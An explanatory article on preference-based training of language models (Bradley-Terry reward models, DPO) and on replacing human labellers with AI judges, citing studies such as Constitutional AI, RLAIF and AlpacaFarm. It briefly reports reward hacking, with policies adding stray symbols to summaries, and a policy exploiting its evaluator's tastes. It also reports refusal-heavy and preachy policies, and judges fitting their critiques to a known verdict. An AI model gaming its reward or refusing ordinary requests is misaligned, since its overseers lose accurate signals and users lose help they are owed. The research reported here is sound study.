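# Replacing human preference labels with a model's judgements, and turning qualitative feedback into reward

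## Where preference labels enter training, and what can replace the human

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answer is better. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which teaches it to continue a document but not to answer a question well. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large model at this stage has to finish a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about senators, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. RLHF is one of the steps that train such a model to answer the question and then stop.

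In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of an agent playing Atari games, and trained the agent on those choices. OpenAI later applied the same idea to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT, which learned from human comparisons between model outputs. Its training method became standard, but RLHF is now only one part of training after pretraining. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer, so preference labels aren't needed. They matter where no such check exists, which is the case for most of what people ask a chatbot.

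Developers train models on example answers to imitate, as well as on comparisons between answers. InstructGPT started with roughly 10,000 examples, and the model from this imitation stage serves as the reference policy in everything below. But good examples are expensive to write, and for tone or tact there is no single correct answer to write down. It is often much easier to say which of two answers is better, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book.

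### From a choice to a reward

In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to take two common painkillers, paracetamol and ibuprofen, together, and the model writes two answers. Answer A correctly says, in two sentences, that most adults can take both at the normal dose of each. Answer B is a page long, with headings and bullet points. Most of it is correct, but one line falsely claims that paracetamol protects the stomach from ibuprofen.

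A labeller reads both answers and picks A. This adds one entry to the dataset: the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "winner") and the other answer $y_l$. The entry does not include her reason for choosing A.

To get from such entries to a number, developers assume that every answer has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

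$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the human rewards for A and B are equal, people choose A 50% of the time. They choose A 62% of the time when its reward is higher by 0.5, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2.

The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 3 and 2.5 predict the same choices as rewards of −1 and −1.5, so pairwise labels can't determine the absolute level, as Liu and colleagues stress. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt wouldn't change the predictions either. So if an answer to the painkiller question scores 2.7 and a poem written for another prompt scores 1.9, the labels give no basis for saying which is better.

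The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

It helps to watch this on one pair. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 62 choose A. Every label for A pulls the gap up a little. Every label for B pulls it down, and pulls harder when the model currently favours A, because the loss is steeper where the model expected the opposite. The pulls cancel at a gap of about 0.5, which is the right answer, even though 38 of the labels pointed the wrong way. (Real datasets rarely hold 100 opinions on one pair. The network has to pool what it can from similar pairs.)

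That loss does not depend on who made the choice. If 100 labels come from a model that favours long, tidy answers and picks B 70 times, the same arithmetic puts A's score minus B's at −0.85. The reward model now scores B above A, and the training curve still looks normal.

### Training the policy without letting it wander

In the last step, the policy writes answers to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

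Chasing the score alone goes badly. The reward model has seen only the kind of answer that the reference policy gives, and outside that territory its scores are guesswork. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

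$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second line is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how many times likelier each answer is under the current policy than under the reference policy, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the answers the current policy gives. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference policy seldom gave. The constant $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. Besides the reward model's limited range, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a second reason for the penalty, which is that the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers without it.

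The penalty does not remove the problem. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google comparison of human and machine labels, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained summarising models with $\beta$ at 0.05, but many summaries still ended in stray full stops and spaces. They suspected reward hacking, meaning that the policy had learned a habit that earned reward without improving the summary. They removed the symbols automatically before showing the summaries to human raters.

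For a given reward, the best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If A and B are the only possible answers and the reference policy gives each half the time, then with a reward gap of 0.5 and $\beta=1$, the trained policy gives A 62% of the time, which is how often people prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$ it gives A 99.3% of the time, so training turns a preference that nearly four in ten people do not share into a near-certainty. The same happens when the preference is mistaken. With a gap of −0.5 and the same $\beta$ of 0.1, the user reads the false line about the stomach 99.3% of the time.

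### DPO, and why it needs no reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, turns that formula around. Solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer the model could possibly give, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and vanishes. What remains contains only the probabilities of the policy and the reference policy, and it goes straight into the reward model's old loss:

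$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The developer can now train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint still applies implicitly, through the reference model. This matches the toy example, where a policy that gives A 99.3% of the time has odds of about 148 to 1, up from 1 to 1. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, and multiplying it by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 0.5, which is the reward gap.

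One property of this loss matters a good deal for what follows. Training weights each pair by how strongly the policy's implied reward disagrees with the label. That is sensible if the label is right. If the label is wrong and the policy already leans towards the better answer, the bad label gets extra weight. (The ordinary reward model loss behaves the same way.)

It is still unclear which route is better. DPO is much simpler to run, and in the DPO paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the reinforcement learning it replaces. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still wins out in practice, without a clear explanation why. Liu and colleagues think the better choice depends on the case, and that a separate reward model can help when labels are scarce or when the Bradley-Terry assumption fits badly. Both routes start from the same kind of preference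 label, so replacing the labeller raises much the same worries in either.

### Why developers want the human out of the loop

The plainest reason to replace human labels is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used around a million preference pairs, which would cost $1 million at a dollar each and $10,000 at a cent each. Lee and colleagues estimated a narrower gap from 2023 prices. A GPT-4 label cost about $0.06, which included asking twice with the answers in swapped order, and a label from a commercial annotation service cost $0.67. Both figures are rough because they leave out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model.

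Labelling speed matters because the policy changes during training. A reward model learns from the initial policy's answers, so it becomes less reliable as those answers change. The obvious solution is to repeatedly collect labels on new answers, but this is slow if people have to label every round.

Some answers are hard for people to judge. A labeller with no medical training cannot tell that the line about the stomach is false unless she looks it up, and Answer B looks more thorough. Human labels are noisy even on easy questions, and longer, more technical answers can only make them noisier. A model trained on a pharmacology textbook might do better, but the bullet points might bias its judgement just as much. Lee and colleagues, who are generally enthusiastic about machine labels, advise against relying on them in medicine, law and employment, where they would keep trained human experts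 as the gold standard. So the ordinary labeller most needs help with questions like the painkiller one, but a machine's help is also hardest to trust there.

### Three stand-ins

Of the possible replacements for a human labeller, a large general-purpose model with written instructions needs the least preparation. The developer shows it the question and both answers and asks which is better. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 labelled pairs of answers for a policy built on the smallest version, with no special training for the job. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which gave reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) its name, is another example.

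A developer who already has some human labels can train a small model on them and have it label the rest of the data, so that people label only a fraction of it. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, did this with a model of 125 million parameters. They split a public dataset of about 100,000 human comparisons in two, trained the model on one part, and had it label the other part with the human labels hidden.

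The third stand-in is an existing reward model that another team trained on different labels. It scores A and B, and the one with the higher score is labelled as preferred. This costs almost nothing, but the labels reflect the preferences of whoever labelled the reward model's training data, and those people may never have seen a medical question.

These categories overlap. Tao and Li's small model labels a pair by computing DPO's implied reward for each answer, so it is also a reward model. Lee and colleagues tried a variant without preference labels, in which the general-purpose model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training and the rating serves as the reward. For the developer, the practical differences are whose opinions the judge reflects and how many new human labels it requires.

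### Two meanings of "weak"

Papers on this subject often call the judge weak, which can mean that it needs few resources or that it is less capable than the policy it helps to train. Tao and Li use the first sense, defining a weak model as one that needs far fewer resources than the top models. Their 125-million-parameter judge was weak in both senses, taking size as a rough stand-in for capability, since it labelled data for policies of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

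A cheap judge can still be more capable than the policy it supervises. In another of their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model, which is cheap next to GPT-4, labels data for a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The opposite case is more troubling, because a company training the most capable model in existence will not find a judge more capable than the policy, however much it spends. The term "weak judge" is best kept for this situation, where the question is whether a judge can recognise a good answer that it could not have written. There is some reason for hope, because RLHF depends on people being able to compare answers they could not easily write. But comparing A with B properly takes one specific fact about paracetamol, and a judge that lacks it has only the length and layout to go on.

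Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels are less noisy but more biased. In the arithmetic above, 38 contrary labels out of 100 did no harm because the fit allowed for them, but a consistent bias towards B became part of the reward. If the rule holds, a million cheap machine labels can be worse than a few thousand expensive human ones. Lambert also says that machine labels have not fully replaced human ones, that companies still treat human data as a major technical advantage, and that no study has properly examined the balance between the two across many kinds of task.

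The other question is how to turn an opinion into a number. If one labeller picks A because it is short and another picks it because B's line about the stomach is false, both produce the same label, and a reward model trained on it may learn that short answers are good. A list of written criteria or a sentence of criticism could keep the reason. But training maximises a single number, so someone still has to decide how much a false line should lower that number.

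## Asking a large general-purpose model for the labels

To get a preference label from a general-purpose model, the developer writes a prompt that ends where the label should go. To compare summaries, Lee and colleagues told the model that it was an expert rater and asked which summary was better. They then gave it the original text and the two candidates, numbered 1 and 2, and ended the prompt with "Preferred Summary=". The natural next token (the word or piece of a word that a language model predicts in one step) is a 1 or a 2.

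A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the developer can use the probabilities of "1" and "2" to measure how strongly the judge favors each answer, without waiting for a written verdict. In the painkiller example, with the correct answer A first and the flawed answer B second, suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18. The other 0.10 goes to tokens that aren't a verdict, so the developer drops it and rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, which gives A 0.80 and B 0.20.

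Then the developer asks again with B first. Now "1", which means B, gets 0.54 and "2" gets 0.36, so A's share after rescaling is only 0.40. The preference flipped because the order of the answers changed. This position bias is common enough that Lee and colleagues query every pair in both orders and average the results, which here gives A 0.60 and B 0.40.

Rounding that to "A wins" would make a hard label. Lee and colleagues keep the two numbers as a soft label, and the reward model's loss for the pair becomes

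$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big],\qquad \Delta=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

where $p$ is the judge's share for A. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, so a label of 0.60 asks for a reward gap of about 0.41. With a hard label $p$ is 1, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets.

One soft label of 0.60 from the judge can roughly replace the labels of 100 people who split 60 to 40. However, the 0.60 is one model's uncertainty, not a measure of how much people disagree. The soft label helps only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives a 60% chance of being better are better about 60% of the time.

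Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, found that their judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated and that soft labels worked much better for them than hard ones. But when the judge reasoned in writing first, it had usually named a winner before giving its verdict, so the probability came out near 0 or 1. They therefore clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%. A 99% label trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 between the two responses' rewards, and clamping reduces that target to at most 0.41. This is crude, because it discards nearly everything except the judge's pick, but a looser clamp of 20% to 80% helped less, and with no clamp the trained policy gave more extreme answers.

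The wording of the instruction makes a fairly small difference. When Lee and colleagues asked only which summary was better, the judge agreed with the human choice on 76.1% of pairs. Defining coherence, accuracy and coverage, as one would for a human rater, raised this to 77.4%, and also asking for a short written rationale raised it to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instruction lowered agreement to 69.8%. By an earlier estimate, people agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in this dataset. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident.

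### Scoring one answer at a time

The judge can also score a single answer, with no rival in view. Lee and colleagues ask for a score from 1 to 10, read the probability of each score, and take the weighted mean:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

Suppose the judge gives answer A a score of 6 with probability 0.1, 7 with probability 0.3, 8 with probability 0.4 and 9 with probability 0.2. The mean score is 0.6 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.7. For answer B, the probabilities of the same scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the mean is 7.4. The most likely score is 8 for both answers, so a judge that gave only its most likely score would report a tie.

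Lee and colleagues then rescale the score to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, A gets 0.49 and B gets 0.42. Training magnifies this small difference. With their KL penalty of 0.05, the formula for the best policy turns an even split between A and B into a 79–21 split in favor of A.

This score can serve directly as the reward, so there is no reward model to train or keep up to date. But the judge has to run on every answer the policy generates during training, whereas it labels a preference dataset only once. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge here to save computation.

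A developer who switches between scores and direct choices should expect different labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares the two formats on the same pairs of answers and finds that the ratings contradict the direct choice in 60% of comparisons, for both human and machine annotators. Tied ratings probably account for a good part of this, since random labels would disagree only 50% of the time if both formats always picked a winner. The weighted mean almost never ties, but it can still favour the worse answer.

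### The first experiments

The method starts with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi if a user asked. They had it criticise its own answer using a written principle and then rewrite the answer, and they fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. That model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out something harmful. A pretrained model then labelled each pair, using one of 16 principles picked at random as its instruction. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

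People were still involved. The reward model learned from these machine labels for harmlessness mixed with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished policies found the one trained on machine labels more harmless than the one trained on human labels, and only slightly less helpful. The result is impressive, but Anthropic had changed its instructions to workers between collecting the human labels and running the final comparison. It had first asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer, which rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". By the final comparison it had told them to prefer answers that explained a refusal, so the policy trained on human labels was judged by a standard its labellers had never seen. The experiment shows that rewriting 16 sentences is much easier than collecting a new set of labels, which is a real advantage, but it is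 weaker evidence on whether the machine judged any given pair better than a person would.

Policies trained this way for too long became preachy and used stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of their replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to steer the judge away from overreacting, and thought the answers improved.

Lee and colleagues made the missing direct comparison by training one policy on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model, then having people rank the outputs. Each policy won 50% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. In helpful dialogue, the machine-labelled policy won 52% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the machine-labelled policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the reference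 policy.

The table shows each policy's win rate, the share of comparisons its summaries won against the reference policy's. Lee and colleagues estimated the second column by fitting win rate as a function of relative length and taking the value at equal length.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Labels from the largest PaLM 2 | 71% | 59% |
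| Labels from a judge the size of the policy | 68% | 59% |
| Direct 1–10 score from that small judge | 74% | 65% |

Correcting for length removes more than half of the gain from preference training, whether the labels came from humans or the large judge. Both trained policies had learned to write longer summaries, about 160 characters compared with the reference policy's 132, and raters like longer summaries. The two kinds of label still perform about equally well after the correction, so the main finding holds.

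A reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices is a shaky guide to the policy it will produce. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted 79.3% of held-out human choices and the one trained on machine labels predicted 74.2%, yet the resulting policies came out equal. Lee and colleagues also trained one policy on labels from a plain instruction, which agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and another on labels from a detailed instruction, which agreed 78.0% of the time. Raters preferred the policy from the detailed instruction 59% of the time, even though its reward model was less accurate. With only two policies, the second result may be luck.

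### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that lets researchers try out training methods cheaply and then repeat only the best ones with real people. Its judge therefore had to reproduce human labels, including their flaws.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, and another human annotator did so 66% of the time. Despite this similar agreement, policies trained on GPT-4's labels behaved differently from those trained on human labels. With human labels, optimising harder against the reward model improved the policy up to a point and then made it worse, which is called overoptimisation. With GPT-4 as both labeller and evaluator, the policy did not get worse, so a researcher relying on that simulator would have concluded that further optimisation was safe.

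Dubois and colleagues suspected that the GPT-4 labels were too consistent. On a scale that measures how far one annotation strays from the majority of three, people scored 0.35 and the single GPT-4 prompt 0.1. They replaced it with a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. This raised the score to 0.43, and the decline appeared. (I would add a second explanation to theirs: where GPT-4 is also the evaluator, a policy that learns to exploit GPT-4's tastes looks like a policy that is improving.)

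The simulator's rankings of the methods and existing models almost perfectly matched those from human labels and human evaluation, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A thousand labels from the noisy pool cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers.

The noisy labels were useless as training data for a real product. In human comparisons with an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, the policy won 44% of the time before preference training and 43% after training on the noisy pool. It won 50% after training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% after training on human labels. Random errors cancel in the long run, but they can still do harm when data is limited. Dubois and colleagues had 10,000 pairs, and flipping a quarter of the labels halves the signal in each. A pair that would get the label A 90% of the time now gets it 70% of the time, so A's lead over B falls from 80 percentage points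 to 40.

The five-point gap between GPT-4 and human labels also differs from the result of Lee and colleagues, who found a tie. It's hard to say why, because the tasks, models and annotators all differ. Part of the reason may be that general instructions leave more room for taste than summaries of Reddit posts do.

### Better labels, or just a better teacher?

In AlpacaFarm, the judge is much more powerful than the policies it trains. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection based on this gap. Many open models of the time first learned to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained on preference labels from GPT-4. The second step improved them, but GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5, so perhaps any use of GPT-4 would have improved them.

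Sharma and colleagues compared training on GPT-4's preference labels with training on answers GPT-4 wrote, using one set of prompts and several base models. In the usual recipe, each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the rest. For most models, this beat plain imitation of GPT-3.5 by more than ten percentage points. But imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without any labels, matched or beat the usual recipe for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers to imitate and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

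This is hard to dismiss because the evaluation favoured the labels. The same model, with the same prompt, supplied the labels and judged the final comparisons, so preference training optimised directly for the evaluation.

They attribute this to which answers the pairs contain. If 100 possible answers were ranked from worst to best, the teacher's might cluster around 80th and the student's around 40th. Even flawless labels on the student's answers can only favour the best of what the student already writes, and it rarely writes anything as good as the teacher does. Imitating the teacher's answers brings the student directly to the teacher's level. In the actual experiments, each pair did include one answer from the teacher, but when the teacher was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 could only choose between GPT-3.5's answer and the student's.

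The base model matters too. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% on pairs built with its own answers and 68.5% on pairs built with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either set.

Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to machine feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but comparing can take a language model more computation than writing because it has to read both answers. They also accept that machine labels could work where the pairs contain good enough answers and the labels are accurate.

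The advice to imitate first and then check whether labels add anything seems sound for a developer who can use a stronger model's answers. If the only available judge is weaker than the policy, imitating it would make the policy worse, so neither the advice nor the objection applies. Most of the favourable evidence doesn't apply either, because it comes from GPT-4 labelling for much smaller models.

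The closest evidence comes from the small judge in the table above. It agreed with people on 62.7% of the summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2, yet the policy it trained did nearly as well as the one trained by the large judge. One reason might be that averaging over both orders turns a verdict based on position into a label near 50%, which barely moves the reward model. But the reference policy in that test had learned from summaries by Reddit users, which were weak. Raters preferred the summaries of the policy trained by the large judge to the Reddit ones 79% of the time. Sharma and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the judge is better than the teacher that supplied the training examples, although the judge here was small.

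The test on helpful dialogue is more convincing because the judge and the starting policy were the same model, with identical parameters. Training on the model's own 1–10 scores produced a policy that raters preferred to the original 66% of the time. No stronger model took part in that step, so the gain must come from the model's ability to recognise better answers than it usually gives.

Later in 2024, researchers at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to get better labels from a modest judge, a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, the model first answers the question itself, then criticises the two candidates using its own answer as a reference, and then picks one. The instruction is as vague as "best for humanity". Policies trained on these labels improved clearly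 on benchmarks, which suggests that a judge needn't be GPT-4 to be useful. The next section covers Tao and Li's comparison of GPT-4 with a much smaller judge trained for the purpose.

### Judges that reason before they score

The judges described so far are all general-purpose models that follow an instruction. By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning on the judging task itself to train judges to reason. This works because a judgement can be checked even when the question being answered has no right answer. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a condolence letter is tactful, but if a dataset records which of two letters people preferred, a program can check whether the judge picked the same one.

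*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) describes such a judge, built on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Given a question and some answers, the judge writes principles that suit the question, uses them to critique each answer, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the first round of training, it produces several judgements per question, and the developers fine-tune it on the correct ones, leaving out questions it always gets right. In the second round, it receives a reward of +1 when it gives its top score to the answer labelled as preferred in the dataset, and −1 otherwise.

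When the correct choice was added to the prompt for questions that the judge kept getting wrong, the judge took shortcuts to the known verdict in some of its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. This is a reason to be wary of written reasoning in general, since a critique can be fluent and end at the right choice even if its reasoning doesn't lead there.

Writing principles does little by itself. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on a set of hard chat comparisons without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. It reached 77.8% with only the principles that had led to correct scores. That selection is partly circular, but the result shows that good principles can help. Principles did help the trained judge, which averaged 69.9% over four benchmarks with them and 67.5% without. A judge in the style of an untrained one, built on the same base model and fitted to the same data, got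 67.8%.

Liu and colleagues improve the results further by running the judge several times with some randomness, so that it generates different principles each time, and adding up the scores. With 32 runs, the average rises to 71.0%. It reaches 72.8% if a second model, trained to spot bad critiques, first removes half of the runs. GPT-4o scored 71.3%. Lee and colleagues had tried repeated sampling on PaLM 2 without special training, and sampling 16 rationales lowered agreement from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness. So repeated judging seems to help only once training has made the varied judgements useful.

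Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (*J1*, 2025) also trained judges by reinforcement learning. They turned prompts with and without checkable answers into judging tasks that a program can mark. The judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer for comparison, and recheck whether each answer was correct. The Fudan researchers had written the second of these steps into their prompt by hand. On the painkiller question, a judge that first writes its own answer has a decent chance of noticing that its answer doesn't include B's false claim that paracetamol protects the stomach. But if the judge shares that misconception, its reference answer will confirm the claim.

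Longer reasoning alone isn't enough to make a model a good judge. On a 300-question sample, DeepSeek-R1, which is known for very long chains of reasoning, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge did after only its first round of training. J1 also beat R1 on some benchmarks using a smaller model.

Ordinary reward models may still do better on factual matters. Liu and colleagues trained one on the same base model and data as the reasoning judge. It scored 66.7% on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers, while the reasoning judge scored 59.8%, or 63.2% with all the extra runs and filtering. The reasoning judge made up the difference on the other benchmarks, mostly on broad tests of helpfulness and harmlessness.

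Cost is another drawback. In the 2023 estimate by Lee and colleagues, a single judgement with a 61-token rationale cost about 3 cents. Running it 32 times would have cost about 90 cents, more than the 67 cents they estimated for a human label, and a list of principles with critiques is much longer than 61 tokens. Prices have dropped a lot since, so cost no longer rules the method out, but it still reduces the savings that are the main reason for using a machine. Delay is also a problem if the judge scores answers during training, because the policy can't update until the judge has finished writing.

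The extra reasoning therefore raises benchmark accuracy by a few points but takes many times the computation. Higher benchmark accuracy may not produce a better policy, and Liu and colleagues list using their judge inside reinforcement learning as future work.

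## Training a small model to give the labels

Reasoning increases the compute a judge needs for each label. Tao and Li instead used a judge that needs almost no compute, the 125-million-parameter model OPT-125M. It is far too small to make a useful chatbot, but a judge only has to pick between two answers that already exist.

Their main dataset was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge learned from the human labels on half of the roughly 100,000 pairs and labelled the other half.

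Tao and Li first trained the small model on the half with human labels to imitate the answers people had preferred, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. They saved a copy as a reference, then trained the model further on the same labels with DPO. To label a new pair, they computed DPO's implicit reward for each answer and labelled the one with the higher reward as preferred. They calculated this reward by dividing the trained model's probability of writing the answer by the saved copy's, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by $\beta$. Suppose DPO has made the model three times as likely as its saved copy to write answer A to the painkiller question, and 1.5 times as likely to write answer B. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the rewards are 0.11 and 0.04, so they would label A as preferred. Dividing by the saved copy's probability matters because B is a page long, and any language model gives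 a page of text a far lower probability than two sentences, however good the page is.

The policy was then trained on the other half of the data in two stages, first to imitate the answers the judge had picked and then with DPO on the judge's labels. For comparison, a second copy of the policy went through the same two stages on the same pairs, but with the original human labels.

Tao and Li scored the finished policies with a gold reward model built on Mistral 7B, a much larger model than the judge. The table gives the average score of each policy's answers.

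| Policy | Labels from OPT-125M | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Gemma 7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |

The judge's labels do better in every row. They also did better for all four OPT sizes on summaries of Reddit posts, and with two other gold reward models the order reversed in only one case out of eight (0.30 against 0.31). When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts, the win rate was close to 50% for all five policies tested. That is consistent with a tie or a modest lead for either side, because 100 prompts leave a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

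The size of the judge made little difference. For the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward was 4.84 with OPT-125M as judge, 4.78 with OPT-1.3B, 4.91 with Llama 3 8B and 4.52 with GPT-4. Tao and Li conclude that a small model trained for the task can give better feedback than a huge one that is only prompted. But the comparison puts GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage, because the other three judges were trained on 50,000 labels by the same crowdworkers, while GPT-4 had to predict those crowdworkers' preferences from an instruction taken from Lee and colleagues.

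The method also worked well with few human labels. When humans labelled one sixteenth of the pairs, about 6,250, the policy reached 4.31, compared with 4.37 for a policy trained on human labels for all the remaining pairs, about 94,000.

### Counting confident labels for more

A judge that barely favours A gives the same label as one that strongly favours A. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) keep Tao and Li's overall plan but also use the strength of the judge's preference. Their judge is a small but otherwise ordinary reward model, built on OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters) and usually trained on 30% of the human labels.

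Their measure, which also differs from Tao and Li's, is the share of test prompts on which a gold reward model scores the policy's answer above that of the fine-tuned model it started from. A score of 50% therefore means that preference training brought no improvement.

They first tried throwing labels away. With OPT-1.3B as the policy, all of the judge's labels gave 66.7%, averaged over the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and the two combined. The most confident 30% of the labels gave 70.0%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy the figures were 60.8% and 66.9%. But the best cut-off varied between datasets, and a developer can't know it in advance. So they kept every pair and multiplied its loss by a weight:

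$$C = 2\big(\sigma(m)-0.5\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin, the judge's score for the answer it picked minus its score for the other. In Bradley-Terry terms, $C$ is the judge's probability for the winner minus its probability for the loser. A margin of 0.2 means 55% against 45%, and a weight of about 0.10. A margin of 2 means 88% against 12%, and a weight of about 0.76. So the clear case counts more than seven times as much as the close one.

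This weighting is similar to a soft label. At the start of DPO, when the policy still equals its reference, a weight of 0.10 gives the same gradient as a soft label of 0.55. Later in training, the soft label's gradient falls to zero once the policy's implied odds reach 55 to 45, while the weighted label keeps moving the policy gently towards the winner. Afzali and colleagues compared their weight only with filtering and with other weights, so their results don't show whether it works better than a soft label. Three alternative formulas averaged between 68.4% and 70.1% with the Qwen models, and theirs averaged 72.7%. The formula that never lets a weight fall below 0.5 averaged 69.4%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from nearly ignoring the close calls.

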